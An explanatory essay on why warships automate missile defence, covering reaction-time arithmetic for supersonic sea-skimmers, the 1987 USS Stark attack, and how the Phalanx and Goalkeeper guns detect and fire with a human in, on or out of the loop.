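# Human reaction time and automatic defence against supersonic missiles

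## How much time a supersonic missile leaves, and how long people take

Automatic missile defence uses weapons that detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person to approve the shot. Warships carry most of these weapons to protect against anti-ship missiles. The best-known example, a radar-guided gun called Phalanx, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that 22 navies had more than 895 of them by early 2007. By then, armies had also begun to use a land version against rockets and mortar shells.

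The reason for leaving people out of the decision is lack of time. A missile at twice the speed of sound (Mach 2, about 680 metres per second near sea level) covers a kilometre in about a second and a half. If it flies only a few metres above the water, the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close, and it can reach the ship some forty seconds after it comes into view. A crew can take part in the defence only if enough of those seconds remain for it to decide. Simple geometry gives a fairly good estimate of how many remain. The evidence on how many a crew needs is patchier and comes from laboratory experiments, a simulation and the testimony of naval officers.

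### The steps of an engagement

Any defence against a missile has to go through roughly the same steps. A radar or another sensor detects an object. A computer links several detections into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity. The crew or the computer then identifies the track, since a fast echo may come from a friendly fighter as well as from a missile. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code, helps with this step. The crew or the computer then decides whether to shoot, chooses a weapon, fires it, and checks whether the shot worked or the ship must fire again.

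Engineers group these steps into larger blocks. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) divides the work into detecting, controlling and engaging. The article came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped the US Navy plan its defences. It counts reaction time from detection to the launch of the defending missile, which includes forming a track, identifying the target, making the decision and choosing a weapon. People may or may not have a role in this part of the engagement, and computers had already taken over some of it by 1993. Ousborne expected better radar processing to cut the time for forming a track from several seconds to less than one.

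### From the horizon to the ship

The clock starts at the radar horizon, the distance at which a low-flying object first comes into the radar's view. For a radar at height h₁ and a missile at height h₂, both in metres, the distance in kilometres is

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the formula in this form. A straight line from a point at height h touches the surface of a sphere of radius r at a distance of about √(2rh). The lower air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a bit further round the curve than a straight line would. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which makes √(2rh) equal to 4.12 kilometres times the square root of the height in metres. The formula adds the distance for the radar's height to the distance for the missile's height. Naval Postgraduate School's *Basic Refraction Principles*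 has the same rule with heights in kilometres, which changes the factor to 130.

A missile flying 5 metres above the water comes over the horizon of a radar at 20 metres when it is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6, kilometres away. At Mach 0.9, just below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 90 seconds. At Mach 2 it takes 41 seconds, and at Mach 3 it takes 27.

RANE's *United States* (2008), an analysis of the threat from supersonic anti-ship missiles, describes a real example of the Mach 3 case, a Russian missile known in the West as Sizzler. Its final stage flies at Mach 3 some 20 feet (6 metres) above the sea. It covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, which implies an average speed well above Mach 2 but rather less than Mach 3.

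A taller mast gives only a little more warning, because the distance to the radar's horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height. Raising the radar from 20 metres to 30 adds about 4 kilometres, or 6 seconds against a Mach 2 missile. If the missile flies at 3 metres instead of 5, that cancels half of the gain.

The formula also assumes average air. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's course material, conditions on a given day may be far from average, and changes of humidity with height can trap radio waves in a layer near the surface, called a duct, and greatly extend a radar's range. A crew could then have more warning than the formula gives, though in practice it may well have less. Ousborne points out that a small missile returns a weak echo, and that near a coast the radar must pick this echo out from reflections off the land behind it. Against a supersonic missile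 with a small echo, Ousborne expected an infrared sensor on the mast to give warning, in some conditions, at nearly twice the range of the search radars then in use. If so, those radars were detecting such missiles well inside the horizon. The 27.6 kilometres is best read as the range a good radar achieves in ordinary weather over open sea.

### The last moment to fire

Not all of the 41 seconds are available for deciding. An interceptor, the missile that a ship fires to destroy the incoming one, takes time to fly out, and the target keeps coming meanwhile. Suppose that the ship wants to hit a Mach 2 missile at a distance of 5 kilometres. (It could wait longer, but Ousborne notes that very close hits may leave debris that strikes and damages the ship anyway.) An interceptor that averages 700 metres per second needs 7.1 seconds to fly 5 kilometres. In those 7.1 seconds the incoming missile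 covers 4.9 kilometres. So the ship has to fire when the missile is still 9.9 kilometres away, about 26 seconds after it appeared. In general,

t = (d − R) / v₁ − R / v₂

where d is the distance at detection, R the distance at which the two missiles are to meet, v₁ the speed of the attacker and v₂ the average speed of the interceptor. The result t is the time budget, the seconds between detection and the last moment at which that shot can still work. The table gives it for a meeting point 5 kilometres from the ship and detection at 27.6 kilometres.

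| Speed of the attacking missile | Time from horizon to ship | Time budget, interceptor at 700 m/s | Time budget, interceptor at 350 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | 90 s | 67 s | 60 s |
| Mach 2 | 41 s | 26 s | 19 s |
| Mach 3 | 27 s | 15 s | 8 s |

The last column uses a speed of 350 metres per second, the average that the National Research Council gives for the Sea Sparrow, which became the standard self-defence missile of NATO ships. The council's figures for the smaller Rolling Airframe Missile imply that it takes about 10 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, which would leave a budget of 23 seconds against a Mach 2 attacker. According to Defense Industry Daily, the SeaRAM launcher also saves seconds by firing the Rolling Airframe Missile on a flat path, where other launchers send their missiles straight up first.

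The detection distance matters far more. If the radar first detects the Mach 2 missile at half the horizon distance, because the echo is weak or the coast produces clutter, the time available with the faster interceptor falls from 26 seconds to about 6.

Radars, computers and launchers also take up some of the available time, which leaves less for people to think. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses a reaction time of 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system with modern characteristics. This is a modelling assumption about a generic system, so it is only a rough guide. If 26 seconds are available, a reaction time of 8 seconds leaves a crew 18 seconds, but in the case at the bottom right of the table it leaves them none.

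If the interceptors miss, or if the ship never fired them, its last defence is the close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher. The National Research Council gives the Phalanx gun a range of 300 metres to 5 kilometres, but describes its effectiveness as low beyond a few kilometres and inside half a kilometre. A Mach 2 missile travels from 3 kilometres away to 500 metres away in 3.7 seconds. The shells leave the barrel at 1.1 kilometres per second, so their flight takes up part of that time.

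### One person's reaction time

Measured reaction times are short enough that reflexes alone don't make people too slow for this task. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button as soon as a pattern appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, including about 18 milliseconds of delay from the screen and mouse. A Mach 2 missile flies about 160 metres in 231 milliseconds.

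A weapons operator's task is closer to a test of choice reaction time, where the right response depends on what appears, than to pressing a button at any signal. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 1,466 adults from the same pool of New Zealand volunteers pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for anything else. The average reaction time rose to 550 milliseconds. People took about 50 milliseconds longer over a wrong letter that shared the target's colour than over one that shared nothing with it, so resemblance slows people even in a task this simple. Resemblance also makes them less accurate, and they pressed the wrong button about one time in fifteen.

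More options slow people further. Under Hick's law, which dates from the 1950s, reaction time rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so each doubling of the options adds about the same amount of time. van 't Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, tested how much of this comes from the number of options itself. Twenty-four people sorted colours and shapes with either four or six keys. Going from four keys to six slowed them by 101 milliseconds on average. For items that came up equally often and equally recently in both conditions, the slowdown was only 52 milliseconds, so much of the overall effect came from items appearing less often and less recently when there were more of them. Practice reduced the overall effect from 137 to 78 milliseconds over the session but didn't clearly eliminate it.

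On warships, drill should therefore shorten reaction times, and crews should respond more slowly to an event they almost never meet, such as a real attack, than to a familiar one. But these effects are small. If the slope in van 't Wout's experiment held up to sixteen alternatives, a person would still answer in about a second. That would leave most of the available time, whether the crew has 26 seconds or only 8.

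### A team's decision time

A warship's crew uses up the available time because the work of responding to a missile is divided among several people. Seeing the missile, identifying it, authorising fire and holding the firing key are tasks shared by a team in the combat information centre, the room where sensor reports come together and officers order weapons to fire.

*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) simulates such a team of eleven people, who coordinate the air defence of a group of ships from a cruiser with Aegis, the US Navy's main system of air-defence radars and missiles. Some of them detect and report: a radar controller, an electronic warfare officer who listens for hostile radars, and an identification supervisor who sends IFF challenges and, when told to, radio warnings. Four officers classify what the others have reported. The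 most senior of these, or the coordinator next in line, then gives orders, and a missile systems supervisor fires. The crew exchange fifteen kinds of reports and six kinds of orders, and every message waits in a queue until its receiver gets to it.

Calfee and Rowe cite earlier research in which air-defence officers classified a track by comparing it with mental templates that drew on 22 factors, including course, speed, altitude, point of origin, radar emissions and the IFF reply. Different people supply this information at different times, so an officer who wants to be sure has to ask for whatever is missing.

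Calfee and Rowe interviewed five specialists with five to fifteen years in naval air defence, many of whom wanted the model to distinguish types of decision-maker. They proposed maximum decision times of 10 seconds for an "aggressive" decision-maker, 20 for a "balanced" one and 30 for a "cautious" one, with any time up to the maximum equally likely. To compare these times with the time budget, suppose three people decide in turn, such as one who classifies the track, one who orders the shot and one who carries out the order. Three balanced people take 30 seconds on average and finish within 26 seconds in only about 35 per cent of cases. Three cautious people do so in about one case in nine. Three aggressive people average 15 seconds and nearly always finish within 26.

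These figures are model settings based on professional opinion rather than measured times. They also cover air defence in general, including slow aircraft that leave minutes for thought, and a crew that sees an obvious missile will surely act faster. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But the model allows seconds per person, while laboratory reactions take fractions of a second, so the estimates could be off by a factor of three without changing which of the two matters more.

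The simulation also hints that training may reduce mistakes much more than it saves time. When Calfee and Rowe varied the skill, experience and fatigue of three key members from one extreme to the other, the time per task changed by 2 to 12 per cent and the error rate by 14 to 67 per cent. This follows partly from the inputs, since the model makes an expert only 20 per cent faster than a novice. Another result is harder to trace to a single input. An inexperienced but rested crew under an expert but exhausted commander did better on nearly every measure than an expert but exhausted crew under an inexperienced but rested commander. Calfee and Rowe concluded that the state of the team matters more than the state of its commander, as one would expect if the time and the errors lie mostly in the exchanges between people.

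Overall, they concluded that anti-ship missiles had become so fast and agile that a crew sometimes cannot communicate, coordinate and react in time. But they also argued that geography, weather and tactics vary so much that air defence needs human judgement and full automation would be dangerous.

Better consoles and software can make a team faster. Calfee and Rowe describe a Navy programme for better consoles that cut the air-defence team by two or three people, which reduced the number of messages, and improved its performance. More recently, the US Air Force tested software support for its air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in a fight. In AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, Colonel Christopher Cannon, who leads the programme behind the experiment, said that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time". Such gains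 would matter a good deal when the team has 26 seconds. In the 3.7 seconds available with the gun, they would matter only if the team shrank to one person who needed no further information.

### What crews in the Red Sea reported

American destroyer crews had to make such decisions under fire from late 2023, when the Houthis, a militia that controls part of Yemen, began attacking shipping in the Red Sea. In February 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, told *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds to make a decision" on whether to shoot. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same range in the broadcast, which is transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. CBS News, in *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, adds that crews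 must often also choose which weapon to use within seconds.

Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney said that his team first had to establish whether the missile was coming towards them and whether it was within reach of their weapons (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). They then had to make sure that nobody was out on deck, where a launch could injure them. This took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish". Robertson also said that he needed complete confidence in the ship's systems and in his tactical action officers, who run the fight from the combat information centre. This was presumably because he had no time to check their work.

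All three officers were talking about ballistic missiles, which come down from a high arc at around Mach 5. Because these fly high, the horizon doesn't hide them for long, and Smith said his ship could detect them one to two minutes out. A sea-skimmer at Mach 2 is slower but gives less warning. The crews also often had an earlier sign of an attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, told 60 Minutes that a Houthi reconnaissance drone often turned up five or ten minutes beforehand. They also had plenty of practice. Nieberg counts 51 engagements by the Carney alone against weapons aimed at merchant ships. Robertson recalled that most of his crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, before they knew what a normal day looked like.

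Against a Mach 2 sea-skimmer, a decision of 9 to 15 seconds leaves 11 to 17 of the 26 seconds for detection, tracking and launch, so a drilled and alert crew may manage the outer defence. The War Zone's *Navy Blasts Supersonic Sea-Skimming Target With SM-2 Missiles In Impressive Video* describes an exercise in which the cruiser USS Philippine Sea and the USS Mason hit a supersonic sea-skimming target with their longer-range Standard missiles, though crews in an exercise face little of the usual doubt about what the target is. There is little time to spare, and each second of delay also reduces the time for a second shot. Against a Mach 3 missile, the decision alone would take most or all of the 15 seconds available.

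Even a good crew cannot report, check and order by voice fast enough to help stop a supersonic missile in its last few seconds of flight. The day before the 60 Minutes team visited the Mason, another American destroyer had to use its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile only a mile away, according to Rev's transcript. A Mach 2 missile covers a mile in 2.4 seconds. The fastest decision that any of these officers mentioned takes almost four times as long, whereas the Dutch Goalkeeper gun completes its entire automatic sequence in about 5.5 seconds.

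### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe people's role in such a system by their relation to the "loop", the cycle from detection to firing. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that shot. The Mason's Standard missiles worked this way, according to Smith. After the ship detected the incoming missile, the captain had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do.

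With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Sea Sparrow's fire control fits this description, since the National Research Council lists it as automatic and "manned only to intervene".

When a human is out of the loop, the system fires by itself and no person is in a position to stop it. The National Research Council calls the original Phalanx "completely autonomous", and in the two or three seconds of a late engagement, this means a human is effectively out of the loop. However, the terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Phalanx can also fire under manual command, and a later version has an infrared camera that puts an operator back in the loop.

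Even a system that fires by itself acts on choices that people made earlier. Calfee and Rowe's model includes a setting on Aegis ships called Auto-Special. The crew specifies in advance what counts as an imminent threat, in essence a fast anti-ship missile very close to the ship. The system then launches missiles at any track that meets those specifications, without a further order. Deciding before an attack what the system may fire at by itself is called prior authorisation. Ousborne had recommended the same approach in 1993, with operators setting rules beforehand to fit the system to the expected threat instead of trying to react to each missile. The person who writes the rule has hours to think about it, but must write it before seeing the track that will trigger the shot.

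## USS Stark, 1987: a crew that ran out of time

An Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf on the evening of 17 May 1987. The ship's officers had known about the aircraft for about an hour, and the ship had a Phalanx gun on board, but the Stark never fired a shot. Two Exocets, French anti-ship missiles that skim the sea at a little under the speed of sound, hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

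Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed the Navy's formal investigation within four weeks. The copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) released under a freedom-of-information request still has its opinions blacked out, but its findings of fact trace the attack almost minute by minute. A 1988 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* adds the distance at which the pilot first fired. Sharp's team built the timeline from testimony, logs and radio recordings, and shifted some recorded times by a minute to make them agree, so the delays below are accurate to about a minute.

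### From first report to first launch

An American radar plane reported the aircraft at about 20:00, and a data link passed the track to the Stark through the destroyer USS Coontz. Captain Glenn Brindel knew of it by 20:05, when it was some 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) away. At 20:15 he stopped in the combat information centre and told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer on watch, to keep a close eye on it. At that point the people who needed to know about the aircraft did, and they still had plenty of time.

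At 20:55 Brindel, by then on the bridge, asked why the Stark's own radar didn't show the aircraft. A petty officer reached over a colleague's shoulder and switched the radar to its 80-mile setting. The aircraft appeared at 20:58, 70 nautical miles out. Brindel had just gone to his cabin, and nobody told him it had appeared.

At 21:02 Moncrief heard that the aircraft would pass about four nautical miles from the ship. In the same minute the aircraft's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds. At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, the petty officer tracking it asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait".

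The aircraft turned towards the ship at 21:05, when it was 32.5 nautical miles away. The petty officer had it on radar the whole time, but no one in the room noticed it turn. The equipment for automatically detecting and tracking radar contacts was out of order, and the watch was organised to collect data for a report it expected to file afterwards. Moncrief saw the new course at 21:07, one or two minutes late (Sharp's findings support either figure). The pilot fired his first missile in the same minute.

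### The last two minutes

Moncrief now told the petty officer to warn the aircraft and an ensign to call the captain. The ensign rang the cabin, got no answer, and tried the bridge, but Brindel wasn't there either. Moncrief then sent the ensign to the weapons control console. Nobody was operating it, but the ship's second in command was sitting there. He had come in three minutes earlier on administrative business and had not asked what was going on. The ensign had to ask him to get up before starting the console. The sailor who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50 without telling Moncrief. A colleague had sent someone to fetch him at 21:04, but he was still away when the missiles hit.

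The crew radioed a first warning at 21:08 to an "unknown aircraft" 12 miles away and a second 37 seconds later, according to the Pentagon report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987). The pilot fired his second missile at about the time of the first warning. Meanwhile a technician got permission to go on deck and arm the chaff launchers, which throw up clouds of metal strips to mislead a missile's radar. Arming them took about 45 seconds.

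A lookout had seen the first launch at 21:07 as a bright light on the horizon, but the report that reached the bridge described it as something on the surface. At 21:09 he called "missile inbound" over the ship's telephone circuit. The call reached the bridge and the sailor handling that line in the combat information centre, but not Moncrief, who was in the same room. The crew locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft about five seconds before the first missile struck. The first missile did not explode, but it spread burning propellant through the sleeping quarters. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later and exploded. Brindel reached the combat information centre between the two hits.

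### Intent, communication and speed

The longest delay was the five minutes between the petty officer's request to warn the aircraft and the first warning. It came from Moncrief's judgement that the aircraft would fly past, not from his reaction speed. He made that judgement knowing the aircraft's position and type, and that its radar had locked on.

There were reasons for thinking so. According to the *Proceedings* account, Iraqi pilots had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship, and the crews of the radar planes labelled these flights "strike support" rather than "hostile". The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed* reports that Admiral Frank Kelso reprimanded both Brindel and Moncrief, but cited in their favour that the attack was unexpected and came from a source the Navy had not considered hostile. The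 Iraqis said their pilot, relying on radar alone in the dark, had mistaken the Stark for an Iranian ship or one helping Iran.

But the crew also had reasons to be more careful. A briefing in February had rated a deliberate attack on an American warship as unlikely but an indiscriminate one as a significant danger, and a message sent only days before the Stark was hit had repeated the warning about indiscriminate attacks. Under the standing orders, ships were not to absorb a first attack. Three days before the Stark was hit, an Iraqi Mirage fighter had come within 39 miles of the Coontz, whose crew found time for all the steps that Moncrief put off. They asked the pilot to identify himself and, while waiting for an answer, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. However, the pilot never turned towards the Coontz, so its crew did not face quite the same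 test.

Some of the failures were in communication. Brindel believed that the ship was at a higher state of readiness than Moncrief and the ensign did, which helps to explain why the weapons console was empty. Nobody told him that the radar had found the aircraft. The lookout's shout, the best known of these failures, probably made little difference because it came only seconds before the impact. The lookout's first report mattered more, because if anyone had recognised the light as a launch, Moncrief would have had about two minutes' warning of the missile.

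Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics. His claim has some merit, because nobody noticed a missile warning from either the air-search radar or the receiver that detects hostile radars. According to the *Proceedings* article, however, the receiver's operator had turned off its audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other work.

Slow reactions, in the ordinary sense, explain little of what happened. Once Moncrief had seen the turn, the crew moved at a reasonable pace. But they had to find the captain, start a console, arm the launchers and send a warning, and they began all of these tasks in the minute of the first launch or later.

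### The same attack at Mach 2

Accounts differ on how far away the pilot fired the missiles, and therefore on how long they were in the air. In the first week the Pentagon gave a range of 11 to 12 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The *Proceedings* article puts the first launch at 22.5 nautical miles. Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post based mainly on the book *Missile Inbound*, gives the same figure for the first launch and 15.5 nautical miles for the second.

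The longer ranges are more believable. The aircraft was 32.5 nautical miles away at 21:05, so it would have had to fly about as fast as an Exocet to be only 12 miles away two minutes later. The early figure may have come from the Stark's first radio call to the aircraft, which was then about 12 miles away.

At Mach 0.9, the first missile would have taken about 136 seconds to cover the 22.5 nautical miles (41.7 kilometres) to the ship, and the second about 94 seconds to cover 15.5. The Pentagon report puts the launches 70 seconds apart, so the second missile should have arrived about 28 seconds after the first, close to the 25 seconds the report gives.

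At Mach 2, the first missile would have arrived 61 seconds after launch. It would have hit the Stark before the pilot fired the second missile, and probably before the first radio warning. The technician would barely have reached the chaff launchers and would not have had time to arm them. Almost everything the crew did after the launch would have come too late, and even a better crew would have had little room for error.

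A faster missile would not have changed what happened before 21:07, though. The crew had the aircraft on its own radar for nine minutes before the launch, and the request to warn the aircraft came four minutes before the launch. The Stark is therefore weak evidence that people cannot react within seconds, because the crew lost most of its time when it still had minutes to act. The case does show that early warning helps a crew only if someone decides to treat it as a warning.

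### A gun that nobody had switched to automatic

Phalanx fires by itself only after someone has put it in automatic mode. No one on the Stark had done so, and the accounts disagree about how close the crew came. Sharp found that the crew left the gun in standby throughout the attack and never even switched it to manual anti-aircraft mode. Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual and was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times). He also said he was in the command centre at the time, whereas Sharp placed him in his cabin until the first hit. According to the *Proceedings* article, the gun was off until the crew put it in standby at 21:08.

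Sharp's version deserves the most weight because he held formal hearings and could call on the Navy's technical experts. Brindel's version is also hard to reconcile with his statement that the gun's radar sounded no alarm, since officials told the Los Angeles Times that it should have done so even in manual mode.

What the crew could still have done depends heavily on whether the gun was in standby all along or off until 21:08. In the days after the attack, Thompson, in *Frigate's weapons turned off?*, quoted a Navy spokesman who said that an energised Phalanx could fire within five seconds, while one that was off needed five to six minutes to get ready. If the Stark's gun was off, the crew had to switch it on by about 21:04, roughly when Moncrief decided to wait, for it to be of any use at 21:09. If it was in standby, the crew might have made up for the earlier mistakes by changing its mode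 even after the first launch.

The gun might not have been able to reach the missiles in any case. They came in from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of its arc of fire and perhaps on the edge of its blind zone. A turn of 60 degrees to the right would have brought them in from the side, but the ship held its course. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the crew's two main errors were the late warning and the failure to turn broadside, according to Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012).

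The gun's condition was also in doubt. A badly connected wire had occasionally made it fail one of its tests, and the crew had neither fired nor calibrated it since 22 March, partly because of a mistaken belief that they could practise only in approved gunnery areas. Brindel knew of the fault but did not report it, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in an emergency setting and the ship had ordered a new part. Officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times thought that the gun would have fired if someone had switched it to automatic.

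Whether it would have hit anything is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports Sharp's conclusion that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if its weapons had been used properly. Aspin's committee was more cautious. It thought the crew could have made a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out. The *Proceedings* article partly supports the committee. Three days before the attack, the Navy had tested a cruiser and a sister ship of the Stark against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico. The ships sometimes lost track of the incoming missile, and the Navy reportedly rated the defences as only "adequate" against the latest version of the Exocet.

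Brindel did not leave the gun in automatic because it might shoot at a harmless aircraft flying low near the ship. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that this made little sense, because a crew could set the system to look only for objects moving as fast as a missile. Navy Matters objects that the gun reaches only about 1,500 yards and could not have hit an aircraft 15 or 20 miles away. That is right for that evening, when the aircraft was expected to come no closer than four nautical miles, still far out of range. But Brindel was describing his usual practice in a crowded gulf, where other aircraft might well come closer.

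Navy Matters would reverse the practice. In a war zone, the crew would keep the gun in automatic and switch it to manual only when a friendly aircraft had permission to approach. The blog would accept occasionally killing a friendly pilot in order to save the ship. A navy may disagree, but it has to decide before an attack whether to put friendly aircraft or the ship at greater risk. On the Stark the choice favoured passing aircraft. Brindel said in 1988 that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner full of pilgrims a few years earlier, and that the Navy had drilled the story into every commander in the Gulf.

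After the attack, the Navy told its ships in the Gulf to defend themselves more aggressively if they believed an attack was imminent, though their alert level stayed the same. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner a year later, Brindel said the fate of the Stark had probably played a part in the Vincennes captain's decision.

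## Goalkeeper and Phalanx: guns that detect, aim and fire by themselves

If someone on the Stark had switched the Phalanx to automatic, the system would have needed nothing more from the crew. Its radars, computer and six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun share one mount and need little from the ship except electricity and cooling water. Goalkeeper, its Dutch counterpart, dates from about the same time and works in much the same way, but fires heavier 30-millimetre shells from seven barrels. General Dynamics' *Goalkeeper* (2024), a brochure from the company that builds the gun and its ammunition feed, reports that more than 50 of the Dutch systems have been delivered.

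### From the first echo to the next target

The sequence begins with a search radar. Goalkeeper's search antenna turns about once a second and can detect objects some 30 kilometres away if the horizon doesn't hide them. It measures direction and distance but not height. A Mach 2 missile flies 680 metres between sweeps, so the computer can work out its speed and course from a few successive echoes and start a track.

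The computer then tests whether the track is a threat. Public descriptions of Phalanx list three conditions: the object must be coming closer, it must be heading for the ship or still be able to turn and hit it, and its speed must lie between a lower and an upper limit, which the crew can adjust within certain bounds. These conditions concern only how the object moves, and Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so it treats a friendly aircraft that meets them as a valid target, just as it would a missile. Goalkeeper can use IFF replies to rule out friendly aircraft.

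If several tracks pass the test, the computer ranks them and engages the most urgent first. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, says Goalkeeper can track up to 30 targets and engage the four most urgent, though other descriptions put the tracking limit at 18. The mount swings towards the chosen target at up to 100 degrees a second, so even a half-turn takes less than two seconds.

A second radar with a much narrower beam now takes over, at a range of about 8 kilometres on Phalanx. Tracking is difficult close to the water because the sea reflects part of the signal and produces a false image of the missile below the surface. If the computer confused the two, the gun would aim too low. According to General Dynamics, Goalkeeper's tracking radar therefore works on two frequencies. The higher frequency produces a beam narrow enough to follow a target just above the waves, and the computer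 constantly compares the quality of the two signals to keep the track when one gets worse.

The shells take time to arrive, so the gun has to aim at the place where the missile will be. If a missile at distance x flies straight at the ship with speed v, and the shells travel at an average speed u, they meet at a distance of

R = x · u / (u + v)

from the ship. NavWeaps gives Goalkeeper's missile-piercing shells a flight time of 0.94 seconds to 1,000 metres, which is an average of 1,064 metres per second. Shells that leave the gun when a Mach 2 missile is 1,500 metres away will meet it 0.86 seconds later, about 915 metres from the ship.

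This works only if the missile keeps to its course. If it starts a turn at five times the acceleration of gravity just as the shells leave the gun, it will be 18 metres from the predicted point when they arrive. If the meeting point is only 300 metres from the ship, the same turn moves the missile about 2 metres. This is one reason these guns do not fire until the missile is so close.

Phalanx opens fire at about 2 kilometres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, the radar tracks both the missile and the stream of outgoing rounds, and the computer shifts the aim until the two coincide. The gun can fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. Later models can fire 100 rounds in 1.3 seconds.

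Finally, the computer checks whether the missile is still a threat. If it isn't, the gun stops firing and turns to the next target. Thales, which makes the complete Goalkeeper system, says the search radar speeds up this change by continuing to scan during an engagement. Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract* adds that Goalkeeper can assess several targets at once. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) calls Phalanx the only close-in weapon in service that performs the whole sequence by itself, but Thales describes Goalkeeper in almost the same terms.

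### What people set and what they can stop

Phalanx has two main modes. In automatic mode the computer runs the entire sequence, including the decision to open fire. In manual mode the computer still detects the target, tests whether it is a threat and aims the gun, but then it shows a "recommend fire" signal and an operator fires the gun from a panel in the combat information centre or from a local panel.

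Before an attack, the crew selects the mode and the speed limits. FAS notes that on ships that link the gun to a central combat system, that system also controls the mode. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2021), a letter from the Dutch defence ministry to the lower house of parliament, explains that a navy crew can set Goalkeeper to react automatically if the expected weapons leave too little time for any other response and the commander has approved it.

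An American convoy in the Persian Gulf used the same arrangement in 1988, when a Silkworm, a large anti-ship missile, flew near it. The captain, Smith, told reporters that he had come within a minute or so of firing a Standard missile at the Silkworm. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that the Phalanx was ready to fire automatically if the missile approached. So Smith made the decision himself for the outer defence, where he had time to think, and relied on prior authorisation for the last few kilometres.

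An operator can override Goalkeeper during an attack and break off the engagement, so *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs to the Dutch government, classes it as a weapon with a human on the loop. The council warns, however, that the operator may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards.

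Reaction times support this warning. If an operator begins to react at the first shot and needs 0.55 seconds, the average in Woods and colleagues' test of choice reaction time, Phalanx will have fired about 40 rounds by then. The operator has a better chance in the few seconds before firing, while the mount turns and the tracking radar locks on, but only if they are watching closely and already have doubts about the target. The council therefore places the real decision earlier, when a commander activates the weapon in a particular place and for a limited time.

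### The 5.5-second figure

Goalkeeper reportedly needs 5.5 seconds from detection to kill against a Mach 2 sea-skimming missile. It starts the engagement when the missile is 1,500 metres away and finishes at 300 metres.

In 5.5 seconds the missile covers about 3.7 kilometres. If it is destroyed 300 metres from the ship, the system must have detected it about 4 kilometres out. The missile then takes about 3.7 seconds to come within 1,500 metres, during which the system has to form a track, test it, turn the gun and aim. These times are plausible, since the blog Naval Gazing reports that Phalanx takes about 3 seconds to react to a new target. The missile crosses the firing zone, the 1,200 metres between the first shot and the kill, in about 1.8 seconds.

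The table shows what is left of the firing zone after different delays if the gun has to wait for a person's approval when the missile reaches 1,500 metres. The figures use Goalkeeper's rate of 70 rounds a second. The two shortest delays are Woods and colleagues' averages.

| Delay before the first shot | Distance the missile covers | Firing zone left | Rounds the gun can still fire |
|---|---|---|---|
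| None | 0 m | 1,200 m | 124 |
| 0.23 s (pressing a button at any signal) | 160 m | 1,040 m | 107 |
| 0.55 s (choosing between two buttons) | 370 m | 830 m | 85 |
| 1 s | 680 m | 520 m | 54 |
| 2 s | 1,360 m | None | None |

An operator who presses the button as soon as the signal appears takes away fairly little of the gun's engagement zone, but adds no judgement. If the operator stops to check, one second removes more than half of the zone and two seconds remove all of it.

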